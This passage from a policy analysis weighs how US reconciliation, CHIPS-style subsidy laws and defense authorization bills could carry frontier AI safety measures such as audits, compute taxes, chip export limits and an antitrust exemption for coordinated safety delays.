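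The bill's limits on lawsuits are a second problem for the emergency powers. Courts normally could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, and only the federal district court in Washington could hear a challenge to a final order. Another section protects licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. In 2025, MacDonough accepted the paid deadlines for environmental reviews but not the limits on other people's right to sue over the results. By that reasoning, the protection for assessors looks especially vulnerable, because it would take away the right to sue from victims who had no part in any federal payment.

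Preemption of state AI safety laws would be difficult to include in a reconciliation bill. State laws stay in force unless Congress displaces them, so a bill that only taxed and spent would leave them in place. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act are offering the industry national uniformity in exchange for binding duties, and the Byrd rule would probably remove both from a reconciliation bill.

The office is the one part that could pass largely intact. Congress could give the Commerce Department several hundred million dollars to hire engineers and test models. But the office would have few powers, because Congress has passed no law for frontier AI comparable to the Clean Air Act, which EPA's new programs in 2022 could rely on for regulations, subpoenas and penalties. The office could test models that developers chose to hand over, and it could pay developers to cooperate, but a budget bill probably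 could not give it the right to demand a model.

Advocates of stricter rules want provisions that the Byrd rule would remove from a reconciliation bill. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, signed a letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026). They set three minimum requirements for a federal law: binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Only the third is compatible with a reconciliation bill, because the bill would not have to mention it.

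### A later budget bill could weaken a safety law

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as an ordinary law, the Byrd rule would also make its audit requirement hard to repeal through reconciliation, for the same reason that Congress could not create the requirement that way. A later majority could probably still use reconciliation to cut the $1 million daily fine to zero, as Congress did with the penalties for missing fuel-economy standards and for going without health insurance.

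The duty would still be partly enforceable without the fine, because the bill lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction ordering compliance. Anyone who defies the injunction risks being held in contempt. Violating an emergency order also carries criminal penalties. Drafters who worry about a hostile future majority therefore have good reason to keep these other sanctions in the bill.

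A later reconciliation bill could presumably also raise an existing fine, for example from $1 million a day to $5 million, because that changes an amount owed to the government. A very large increase might look like a new policy, though. A party that has enough votes for a weak safety law now could strengthen the law's penalties later with a simple majority.

### Taxes on AI

Taxes fit a budget bill much better than mandates do, and Congress has reasons to tax AI that have nothing to do with safety. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), start from the concern that AI could erode the wages and human consumption on which governments now rely for revenue. They assess taxes on robots, computing power and tokens largely in that light. (Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes.)

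A bill reported in September 2026 would tax tokens. Such a tax is a plausible source of revenue because it grows with AI use, but it is poorly aimed at catastrophic risk. A chatbot that answers a billion routine questions uses far more tokens than a model that helps one person design a weapon, so nearly all the tax would fall on harmless use. If the tax covered only sales to customers, it would also miss models that a developer uses internally, which the FRONTIER Act specifically includes.

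A special tax on AI profits would do even less for safety, because a developer that loses money would owe nothing, however dangerous its models were. Such a tax might still be good policy if AI made a few companies extremely rich, and it would easily pass the merely incidental test.

A tax on training compute tracks the risk more closely, because the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable models. The FRONTIER Act uses computing operations to determine which models it covers. But a flat tax charges careful and reckless developers the same rate. At a few percent, it would slow training only slightly and could leave less money for safety work. To make developers more careful, the tax has to depend on how they behave.

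### A lower rate for audited developers

Suppose Congress taxed spending on training compute at 5%, but at only 1% if an independent auditor had examined the developer's safety practices. A company that spends $10 billion a year on training compute would owe $500 million without the audit and $100 million with it, so the audit would lower its tax bill by $400 million a year.

| Yearly spending on training compute | Tax without an audit | Tax with an audit | Value of the audit |
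|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $25 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $500 million | $2 billion |

This works like the wage conditions on the clean energy credits, where most of the money also depended on a choice by the company. The incentive would be very strong for the largest developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would face a maximum fine of $365 million for skipping its audit for a whole year. Under the hypothetical tax, the same choice would cost the $10 billion developer slightly more, even though skipping the audit would be legal.

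The incentive is weaker for smaller companies. If an audit cost $20 million, including staff time and delays, a developer that spends $500 million on compute would gain nothing from getting one. Congress could set a minimum tax for unaudited developers, or accept that the policy is mainly for the biggest companies.

### Would the tax pass?

The basic design would probably survive the Byrd rule. The tax raises revenue directly, and the audit determines how much each company owes. Deleting the audit condition would change the revenue estimate, so the condition passes the rough test for being a term of the tax. The tax would reduce the deficit, so it could be permanent.

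The tax would raise substantial revenue even if every developer accepted audits. Five developers that each spent $10 billion a year would together pay $500 million a year, or $5 billion over ten years. That is not far below the $6.35 billion that the Congressional Budget Office expected from the methane fee. If all five refused audits, they would pay $25 billion. If audited developers paid no tax instead of 1%, full compliance would raise nothing. A large charge that companies could avoid entirely by obeying would also look more like a penalty for breaking a rule.

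Opponents could still reasonably argue that the tax is an audit mandate in disguise, much as Republicans called the clean electricity program a standard in disguise. Under Gould's findings, being a new program with an obvious regulatory purpose would count against the tax, but the parliamentarian's office's general acceptance of taxes would count in its favor. The rate difference therefore has a better chance than the clean electricity program had, but its success would not be certain.

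The details of the audit would be harder to protect. A rule that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer is probably a term of the tax, because more companies would qualify for the lower rate if auditors with such an interest could certify them. A requirement to give the auditor access to unreleased models could pass for the same reason. But the FRONTIER Act also requires licensed assessors to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. That duty falls on someone who does not pay the tax, and it does not affect the amount owed. It has much the same flaw as the private lawsuits in the 2025 moratorium.

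Drafters would also have to decide what counts as an audit. The clean energy credits could use the government's existing method for setting prevailing wages, but there is no equivalent federal standard for auditing frontier AI. The Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax law, could put a short definition in the bill and let the Treasury fill in the rest, but the Treasury has little experience with AI safety. A full licensing system for auditors would more naturally belong to the Commerce Committee, and placing it in the tax part of the bill would invite a jurisdictional objection. The tax would be easier to write if Congress had already passed something like the FRONTIER Act, because the tax provision could then refer to the organizations licensed under that law.

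Congress would need to choose between rewarding an audit and rewarding a good result. If any completed audit earns the lower rate, a developer could receive a terrible report and still save $400 million. If only a favorable report earns it, the auditor's opinion is worth $400 million to the client paying for it. The FRONTIER Act bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the results, but an auditor may still worry about losing the client next year. The government could choose the auditors, or pay them from the tax revenue, which would help with that problem and add some ordinary federal spending to the program.

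### If a developer prefers to pay

A developer that refused the audit could pay $500 million and carry on, which would make business sense if the audit cost it more than $400 million. For example, if the audit delayed a new model by six weeks and each week cost $100 million in lost sales, the developer would lose $600 million by accepting the audit and save only $400 million in tax, so it would pay the tax.

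The government would also have to consider that developers who refused an audit and paid instead might be riskier than average. A company with good safety practices gives up little by letting an auditor in, while one that has cut corners, or that expects its new model to do badly, has more to fear, especially if the report becomes public. Some companies would refuse for innocent reasons, such as fear of leaking trade secrets to an auditor who also works for a rival.

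An AI security office might not know which developers had paid the higher rate, because federal law generally keeps tax returns confidential and the IRS could not simply give the office a list of unaudited developers. Congress would have to write an exception, and opponents could argue that sharing the list has no budget effect. It may be better to require developers to publish their audit reports to get the lower rate. Anyone could then see which large developers had not published one.

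Congress could raise the rate to discourage companies from refusing an audit. At 50%, the unaudited company would owe $5 billion, and few developers would pay that to avoid an audit. But the higher the rate, the more the tax works like a mandate. In 2012, the Supreme Court upheld the penalty for going without health insurance as a tax, partly because it was low enough that people might reasonably choose to pay it. A parliamentarian could easily distinguish taxes from mandates in a similar way. The tax is therefore more likely to survive the Byrd rule at a rate that some companies might be willing to pay, and those could be the companies that most need an audit.

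### Prices and limits

Economists have a well-known way to think about this choice. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman compared a regulator who sets a price, such as a tax on pollution, with one who sets a quantity, such as a limit on it. The regulator has to choose before knowing exactly what it will cost companies to comply. Under a price, the cost per unit is known but the amount of pollution is uncertain. Under a limit, the amount is known but the cost is uncertain. In Weitzman's model the advantage of the price is:

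advantage = σ² × (C − B) ÷ (2 × C²)

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs. C is how quickly the cost of each further cut in pollution rises, and B is how quickly the benefit of each further cut falls. A price is better than a limit if C is larger than B, and worse if C is smaller. With σ² = 4 and C = 2, for example, the price has an advantage of 0.75 if B is 0.5, but a disadvantage of 4 if B is 10.

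A price works fairly well for controlling carbon dioxide. The gas builds up in the atmosphere over many decades, so each tonne adds a little harm, about as much as the tonne before it. If a carbon tax is slightly too low and companies emit 5% more than expected this year, the extra damage is roughly proportional, and the government can raise the tax next year. This is why the tax credits and fees in the Inflation Reduction Act could achieve much of what a limit on emissions would have, even though they were less certain to reach a particular target.

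Frontier AI could be very different, because one unsafe model might do most of the harm. A policy that persuades nine out of ten developers to be careful might not remove nine-tenths of the danger. In Weitzman's terms, B may be very large near the point where every dangerous model is under control, which would be a reason to set a limit.

How much this matters depends on which developers refuse the audit. Suppose there are ten developers and two cases. In the first, each developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe without an audit and a 0.2% chance with one. In the second, nine developers each have a 0.5% chance per year without an audit and a 0.1% chance with one, while the tenth has a 5% chance without an audit and a 1% chance with one. Only the tenth developer prefers to pay the tax.

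| Expected catastrophes per 100 years | No audits | Nine audits, one refusal | Ten audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers equally risky | 10 | 2.8 | 2 |
| The one that refuses is the riskiest | 9.5 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

(These numbers are invented, and real audits might reduce the risk by much less than four-fifths.)

The tax achieves 90% of what a fully effective mandate would if the developers are alike, but less than half if the riskiest one refuses to change its behavior. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest if a few developers are much more dangerous than the rest and the tax doesn't change what they do. Both conditions are plausible but uncertain.

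The FRONTIER Act is also only partly a limit, because a company could in principle pay a fine of $1 million a day and keep violating the rules. The bill differs from a tax because a court can order the company to comply and the Secretary of Commerce can stop a particular model. Those powers address the case in which one model does most of the harm, but they are among the parts of the bill least likely to survive the Byrd rule.

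### What money and information could still do

Federal money could reduce the risk considerably, even if the government had no power to stop a model. A well-funded office could find dangerous abilities that a developer had missed, and most developers would presumably want to know about them. It could also test models in secure government facilities, which might win over a company that refused a private audit for fear of leaks.

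Some spending would help even if a developer ignored the government. Money to secure hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks would reduce the damage from an AI-driven attack, even if nobody had audited the model involved. Stockpiles and early-warning systems would do the same for pandemics. These are ordinary federal programs, and they would face fewer problems under the Byrd rule than any attempt to direct developers, provided the right committees had reconciliation instructions.

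Information would also make later regulation easier. Congress does not know how much a good audit costs or how often one would find a serious problem. A few years of tax returns and published audit reports would help answer both questions. An office that had already hired experts and tested many models could also enforce a mandate much sooner than a new office could, and the methane fee showed how much delay can matter.

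These benefits are real, but they depend on time and cooperation. If a federal test found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the office could warn the developer and the public. A developer that disagreed could still release the model unless another law prevented it. A budget bill could make such a release less likely, which is a reasonable basis for supporting one, but it would not adequately replace emergency powers if such a model were imminent.

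### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They could then pass a reconciliation bill without Republican votes, but President Trump would still have to sign it. If he vetoed it, Democrats would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which is harder than defeating a filibuster.

Reconciliation bills can become law under divided government. President Clinton signed bills from a Republican Congress in 1996 and 1997, after long negotiations. An AI tax could pass this way if Trump wanted the revenue, or if Democrats combined it with something he wanted enough to accept the tax. A tax that only Democrats supported would have little chance.

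Reconciliation is also less useful in these conditions, because a bill that Trump is willing to sign will often attract some Republican senators. With 60 votes, its sponsors could include provisions the Byrd rule forbids, such as audits and emergency powers. Reconciliation would help mainly if Trump supported an AI tax and most Republican senators did not, which is possible but a narrow basis for a legislative strategy.

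Republicans control Congress until the new members take office in early January, but their third reconciliation bill had stalled by late November. This Congress is very unlikely to create an AI tax or AI security office, because either would need a place in that bill, the agreement of nearly every Republican senator and a great deal of work in a few weeks.

After that, neither party can control the House, the Senate and the presidency together before January 2029. Supporters of AI legislation should probably start drafting well before then, given how hard it was to design a clean electricity program that could both comply with the Byrd rule and win the fiftieth Senate vote.

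The two safety bills have a more immediate deadline. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still collecting comments on their outline in November. Both bills have supporters in each party, so they have a better chance under divided government than a party-line tax. They will need that support to get 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

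## Industrial-policy and defense bills as other routes

A bill with 60 votes in the Senate does not have to satisfy the Byrd rule, which applies only to reconciliation. Its sponsors still need time on the Senate floor, which most bills never get, so they often look for a larger bill to attach it to. Congress has used two such larger bills for chips and AI. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 put conditions on subsidies, much as a budget bill would. The annual defense authorization bill can also impose requirements on companies that receive nothing from the government.

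### What the CHIPS Act bought

The Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act on July 27, 2022, by 64 votes to 33, eleven days before it passed the Inflation Reduction Act by a single vote. Seventeen Republicans voted for the CHIPS Act, many because they worried about relying on factories in Taiwan for advanced chips.

The reconciliation bill could have stopped the chip bill from passing. In June the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, threatened to block the chip bill as long as Democrats pursued a party-line budget bill. Manchin and Schumer announced their climate agreement hours after the Senate voted on the chip bill. House Republican leaders then urged their members to vote against the chip bill, but it passed the House the next day. A majority that wants a bipartisan bill and a reconciliation bill in the same year has to consider which to pass first.

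The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion to support chip factories in the United States. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of a factory, under section 48D of the tax code. Another part of the act authorized much larger sums for scientific research but didn't supply the money. That part would have been extraneous under the Byrd rule in a reconciliation bill.

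The main condition on the factory grants concerns China. For ten years after the award, the recipient may not materially expand its capacity to make semiconductors in a "country of concern," which means China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Commerce Department's 2023 rule counts a 5% increase as material. The limits are looser for older types of chip. An existing plant can grow by up to 10%, and a company can build a new one if at least 85% of its output ends up in products used in the same country.

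If a company breaks this condition and does not cancel the expansion in time, the government takes back the whole grant. The same penalty applies if the company knowingly does joint research or licenses technology with certain foreign entities in areas that raise national security concerns.

Section 48D has a similar ten-year limit. A company that breaches it must repay its past credits in full, unless it abandons the expansion within 45 days of a notice from the tax authorities. On $20 billion of qualifying costs, the 2022 credit was worth $5 billion. Breaking the terms would have made sense only if an expansion in China was worth more than that credit plus any grant.

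These subsidy conditions could probably have gone into a reconciliation bill, as the limits on foreign suppliers did in the 2025 budget law. Democrats needed 60 votes for the chip bill mainly because it included research provisions and because they wanted Republican support, and much less because of the conditions.

### Companies that take no subsidy

The conditions matter most to companies with factories in both the United States and China. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory chip makers, have large plants in China and gave up some freedom to expand there in exchange for American grants.

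But the conditions don't bind chipmakers that decline the money, and they were never going to affect China's own manufacturers. They also don't apply to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, which hires other companies to make its chips and so had no factory for the program to subsidize. Even if Nvidia had taken a grant, the terms would have limited where it could make chips but placed very few limits on who could buy them.

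Export controls cover that gap because they are mandates. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix ship American tools to their Chinese plants, and it later replaced it with yearly approvals. The department could have done this even if neither company had ever received federal money.

A grant program for frontier AI developers would have the same weakness as the CHIPS Act, perhaps to a greater degree. Chip factories are so expensive that $39 billion changed where companies built them. The largest AI developers can raise vast sums privately, so they would accept an unwelcome audit only in exchange for a very large grant or something scarcer than money. Smaller developers would be easier to attract, but they are less likely to be training the most dangerous models.

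### How the terms changed after 2024

Republicans treated the chip credit far better than the clean energy credits. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act raised it from 25% to 35% for factories that start operating after 2025 and left the ten-year limit in place. The $20 billion factory now earns a $7 billion credit, so its owner would lose $2 billion more by expanding in China. Congress kept the end of 2026 as the deadline for starting construction.

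In August 2025 the Trump administration renegotiated Intel's CHIPS Act grants. It agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, the largest American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, including $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had been awarded but had not yet received. Intel said the deal also removed the profit-sharing and repayment terms on the $2.2 billion it had been paid earlier.

The Commerce Department added profit-sharing to the program on its own initiative, so it was free to drop the condition. The limit on expanding in China comes from the statute, and Intel's amended agreement still restricts expansion in certain countries. Drafters who want a condition to survive a change of president should therefore write it into the law rather than leave it to the agency that signs the contracts.

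Members of Congress have also tried to add conditions later. Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024) describes the Chip EQUIP Act, which would have made chipmaking equipment from foreign adversaries ineligible for federal funds. A company could get a waiver if the United States and its allies did not make the equipment in sufficient quantity or quality. Its sponsors tried to attach the act to that year's defense bill, but the act did not become law.

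### Why the defense bill attracts other bills

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the US military. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and the Senate Armed Services Committee counts the bill for fiscal year 2027 as the 66th. Since leaders of both parties expect it to pass, members try to add measures that would struggle to get their own vote.

Those measures can be true mandates. The Export Control Reform Act, the law behind today's chip export controls, passed as part of the defense bill for fiscal 2019. It lets the government bar a company from selling a product abroad, with criminal penalties for violations, whether or not any federal payment is involved.

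The defense bill is a weaker way to fund programs because it authorizes spending, while separate appropriations laws normally supply the money. The CHIPS grant program began in the defense bill for fiscal 2021 but had almost nothing to spend until the 2022 act funded it. A defense bill could similarly create an AI security office without funding it.

### Preemption and chips in the fiscal 2026 bill

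Republican leaders turned to the defense bill (the NDAA) in November 2025, four months after the Senate removed the state AI moratorium from the budget bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were seeking support for a new ban on enforcing state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump backed the idea: "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill."

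This time supporters could write preemption as a direct order to every state instead of a condition on broadband grants, but they needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate. Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the proposal "a poison pill." Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that the proposal had nothing to do with defense, and noted that few prominent Republicans besides Scalise had spoken up for it.

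The compromise text, released in early December, ran to more than 3,000 pages and did not include preemption. MeriTalk attributes the omission to strong resistance in both parties. Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws within days.

A proposal on chip exports got much further but also failed. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip manufacturers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in the defense bill it passed 77 to 20 in October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Mondaq reports that a similar House proposal from Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi never reached a floor vote.

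That left the decision to the negotiators who combined the two bills. Microsoft supported the act and Nvidia opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). The Hill (2025) reported that the White House also resisted it. The negotiators dropped the provision, even though the Senate bill containing it had passed by a large majority.

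The final bill did include one mandate on private companies, a set of restrictions on American investment in sensitive Chinese industries. Investors must obey them whether or not they have ever received federal money. Congress had left the restrictions out of similar legislation the year before, according to The Star's *US Congress unveils bill with curbs on China tech investment* (2025). Fox News reported that the bill also created a committee to forecast the long-term development of AI. Trump signed the bill on December 18 (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025).

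The investment rules show the advantage of using an annual bill. A provision dropped from one defense bill can return in the next with more support, whereas a party may get only one or two chances at reconciliation before it loses its majority.

### The chip bills in the fiscal 2027 negotiations

The Senate's planned manager's amendment to the fiscal 2027 bill included three stronger proposals on chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that senior senators negotiate before the floor debate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three proposals, and American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, lists the vote margins.

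| Bill | What it would do | House committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress a say over exports of advanced AI chips to countries such as China, and ban sales of the most advanced ones for 18 months | 42–2 |
| Chip Security Act | Require technology that verifies the location of advanced AI chips, to make smuggling harder | 42–0 |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China as the United States does | 36–8 |

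All three bills would affect companies that the CHIPS Act could not reach. Nvidia would have to follow the first two even if it wanted nothing from the government. The tech industry has lobbied against all three. The AI OVERWATCH Act also responds to the Trump administration's decision to let some advanced chips go to China in return for a 25% tariff payment to the Treasury. Lawfare describes the bill as a bipartisan effort to set limits on that policy.

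The sponsors shortened the ban from two years in the earlier House version to 18 months to get it into the Senate package. The ban would expire before the next president takes office unless Congress renewed it.

The House passed its own defense bill on July 22, 2026, by 219 votes to 206. According to MeriTalk, six Democrats voted for it and seven Republicans voted against it. Members had submitted chip amendments, including one to require licenses for AI chip exports, to the House Rules Committee (2026), which decides what reaches the House floor. But *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in late August three conservative groups were still asking House leaders to put the three bills in the final legislation, which suggests the House text lacked them. The House text did include language urging allies to keep Chinese chips out of their defense supply chains.

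The Senate was in worse shape. Democrats refused on July 14 to let debate begin, because they opposed the war with Iran and the cost of the bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, still had to compare the House-passed bill with a text that only the Senate committee had approved. The chip proposals therefore went into the last weeks of the year without a vote of the full Senate. If Congress does not finish the bill before the new members take office in January 2027, their sponsors will have to begin again. (The party-line defense package that Senator Thune was considering in November is a separate reconciliation bill.)

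### An antitrust exemption for AI safety

The proposal closest to frontier AI safety came from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Banks. Antitrust law normally forbids competitors to agree on holding back a product, so AI companies that jointly delayed a dangerous model could face a lawsuit. The senators' amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would protect two kinds of cooperation:

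- Companies could share information or help each other with serious AI security risks, as long as they acted in good faith and almost entirely for that purpose.
- They could coordinate a delay or limit on developing, testing or releasing AI, if they first told the Attorney General in writing which risk they had in mind and how far the restriction would go.

The list of risks includes AI that helps someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, AI that escapes human oversight, AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to either, and theft of a model by China or another adversary.

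The exemption has several safeguards. A company that relied on it in court would have to prove its good faith, and the Attorney General could ask a judge to stop a deal that was really about suppressing competition. The amendment also says that information-sharing cannot become a cover for fixing prices or dividing up markets. That sentence does not extend to joint delays, presumably because a joint delay is itself a restriction on competition. (The text was not quite finished. It refers to companies "described in section 3," but the amendment has no section 3, which looks like a remnant of a separate bill.)

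This would allow developers to make an agreement but would not require any of them to delay anything, so a developer that expected to gain from its rivals' caution could stay out. Because it has no budget effect, a reconciliation bill could not include it, and the defense bill suits it much better.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, and that the AI safety debate had since made the effort more significant. The Schiff-Banks text was filed for the floor on July 13, the day before Democrats blocked debate.

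### The limits that replace the Byrd rule

An ordinary bill is not subject to the parliamentarian's advice on what counts as budgetary, but it needs 60 votes, which gives the minority a veto over everything in it. Even a good AI provision can stall because of the bill that carries it, as the July vote shows. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) describes a dispute about the war, not about the chip bills or the antitrust exemption.

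Committees also guard their jurisdiction. The Armed Services committees write the defense bill, but other committees handle export controls, commerce and antitrust. Negotiators usually want the relevant committees' agreement before accepting a measure on those subjects, so a chair can keep one out by privately refusing. A broad AI safety law would need several such agreements.

The last stage is the least predictable. Party leaders and a few committee heads settle the final text in private and trade unrelated provisions. In 2025 a ban on a central bank digital currency became tied to a housing package, and Fox News reports that the ban was dropped because House aides would not accept what keeping both required. In late 2024 House Speaker Mike Johnson and Schumer worked on a package of AI measures for must-pass legislation, but the deal never materialized, according to Axios (2024).

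No general rule requires a defense bill to be about defense. Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* notes that the House attached the SAVE America Act, the voter identification bill that had caused Trump's quarrel with MacDonough, to its fiscal 2027 version. Still, a national-security argument helps a great deal in reaching 60 votes. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) reports that Taiwan, AI and supply chains were at the top of both chambers' proposals. That emphasis favors limits on chip sales over consumer protections and encourages sponsors to describe a safety problem as a contest with China. The Schiff-Banks amendment is unusual in listing loss of human control as a separate danger.

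The defense bill also gives Congress more practical control over the Pentagon than over anyone else. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate version restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. Congress could similarly require the military to buy AI only from developers that accept outside audits. The requirement would not reach developers willing to give up military contracts, but it would be easy to defend as defense policy.

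| | Reconciliation bill | Subsidy law like CHIPS | Defense bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate votes | Simple majority | Usually 60 | Usually 60 |
| Can it contain mandates? | Only as terms of a tax or payment | Yes, but CHIPS relied mainly on conditions | Yes |
| Whom it binds | Those who owe the tax or take the money | Mostly those who take the subsidy | Anyone the text covers, with or without federal money |
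| How opponents can undo it | Another reconciliation bill, or an agency that delays the grants | The agency renegotiates its own terms, or Congress changes the money by simple majority | Repeal usually needs 60 votes, but an agency can enforce it weakly and some provisions expire |

Outside reconciliation, a subsidy law and a defense bill both need 60 votes in the Senate, so a coalition with that many senators has little reason to rely on subsidies alone. Subsidies make sense when companies need to build something expensive, such as chip factories. They are a poor way to stop a developer from releasing an unsafe model, because the developer can refuse the money.

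The whole FRONTIER Act would be hard to fit into a defense bill. The easiest parts to include would be protection of models from foreign theft and reports to the government about models that could help build weapons. Licensed assessors and preemption would involve more committees and be far more contentious. The bill trades binding duties for national uniformity, and splitting it would break that bargain. Negotiators dropped preemption when supporters offered it alone in 2025, and duties without preemption might lose many of the Republicans needed for 60 votes.

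Next year, Democrats will chair the committees that write the fiscal 2028 bill. They could put AI safety mandates in the first draft, which is a better starting point than a late amendment, but they would still need the same votes.
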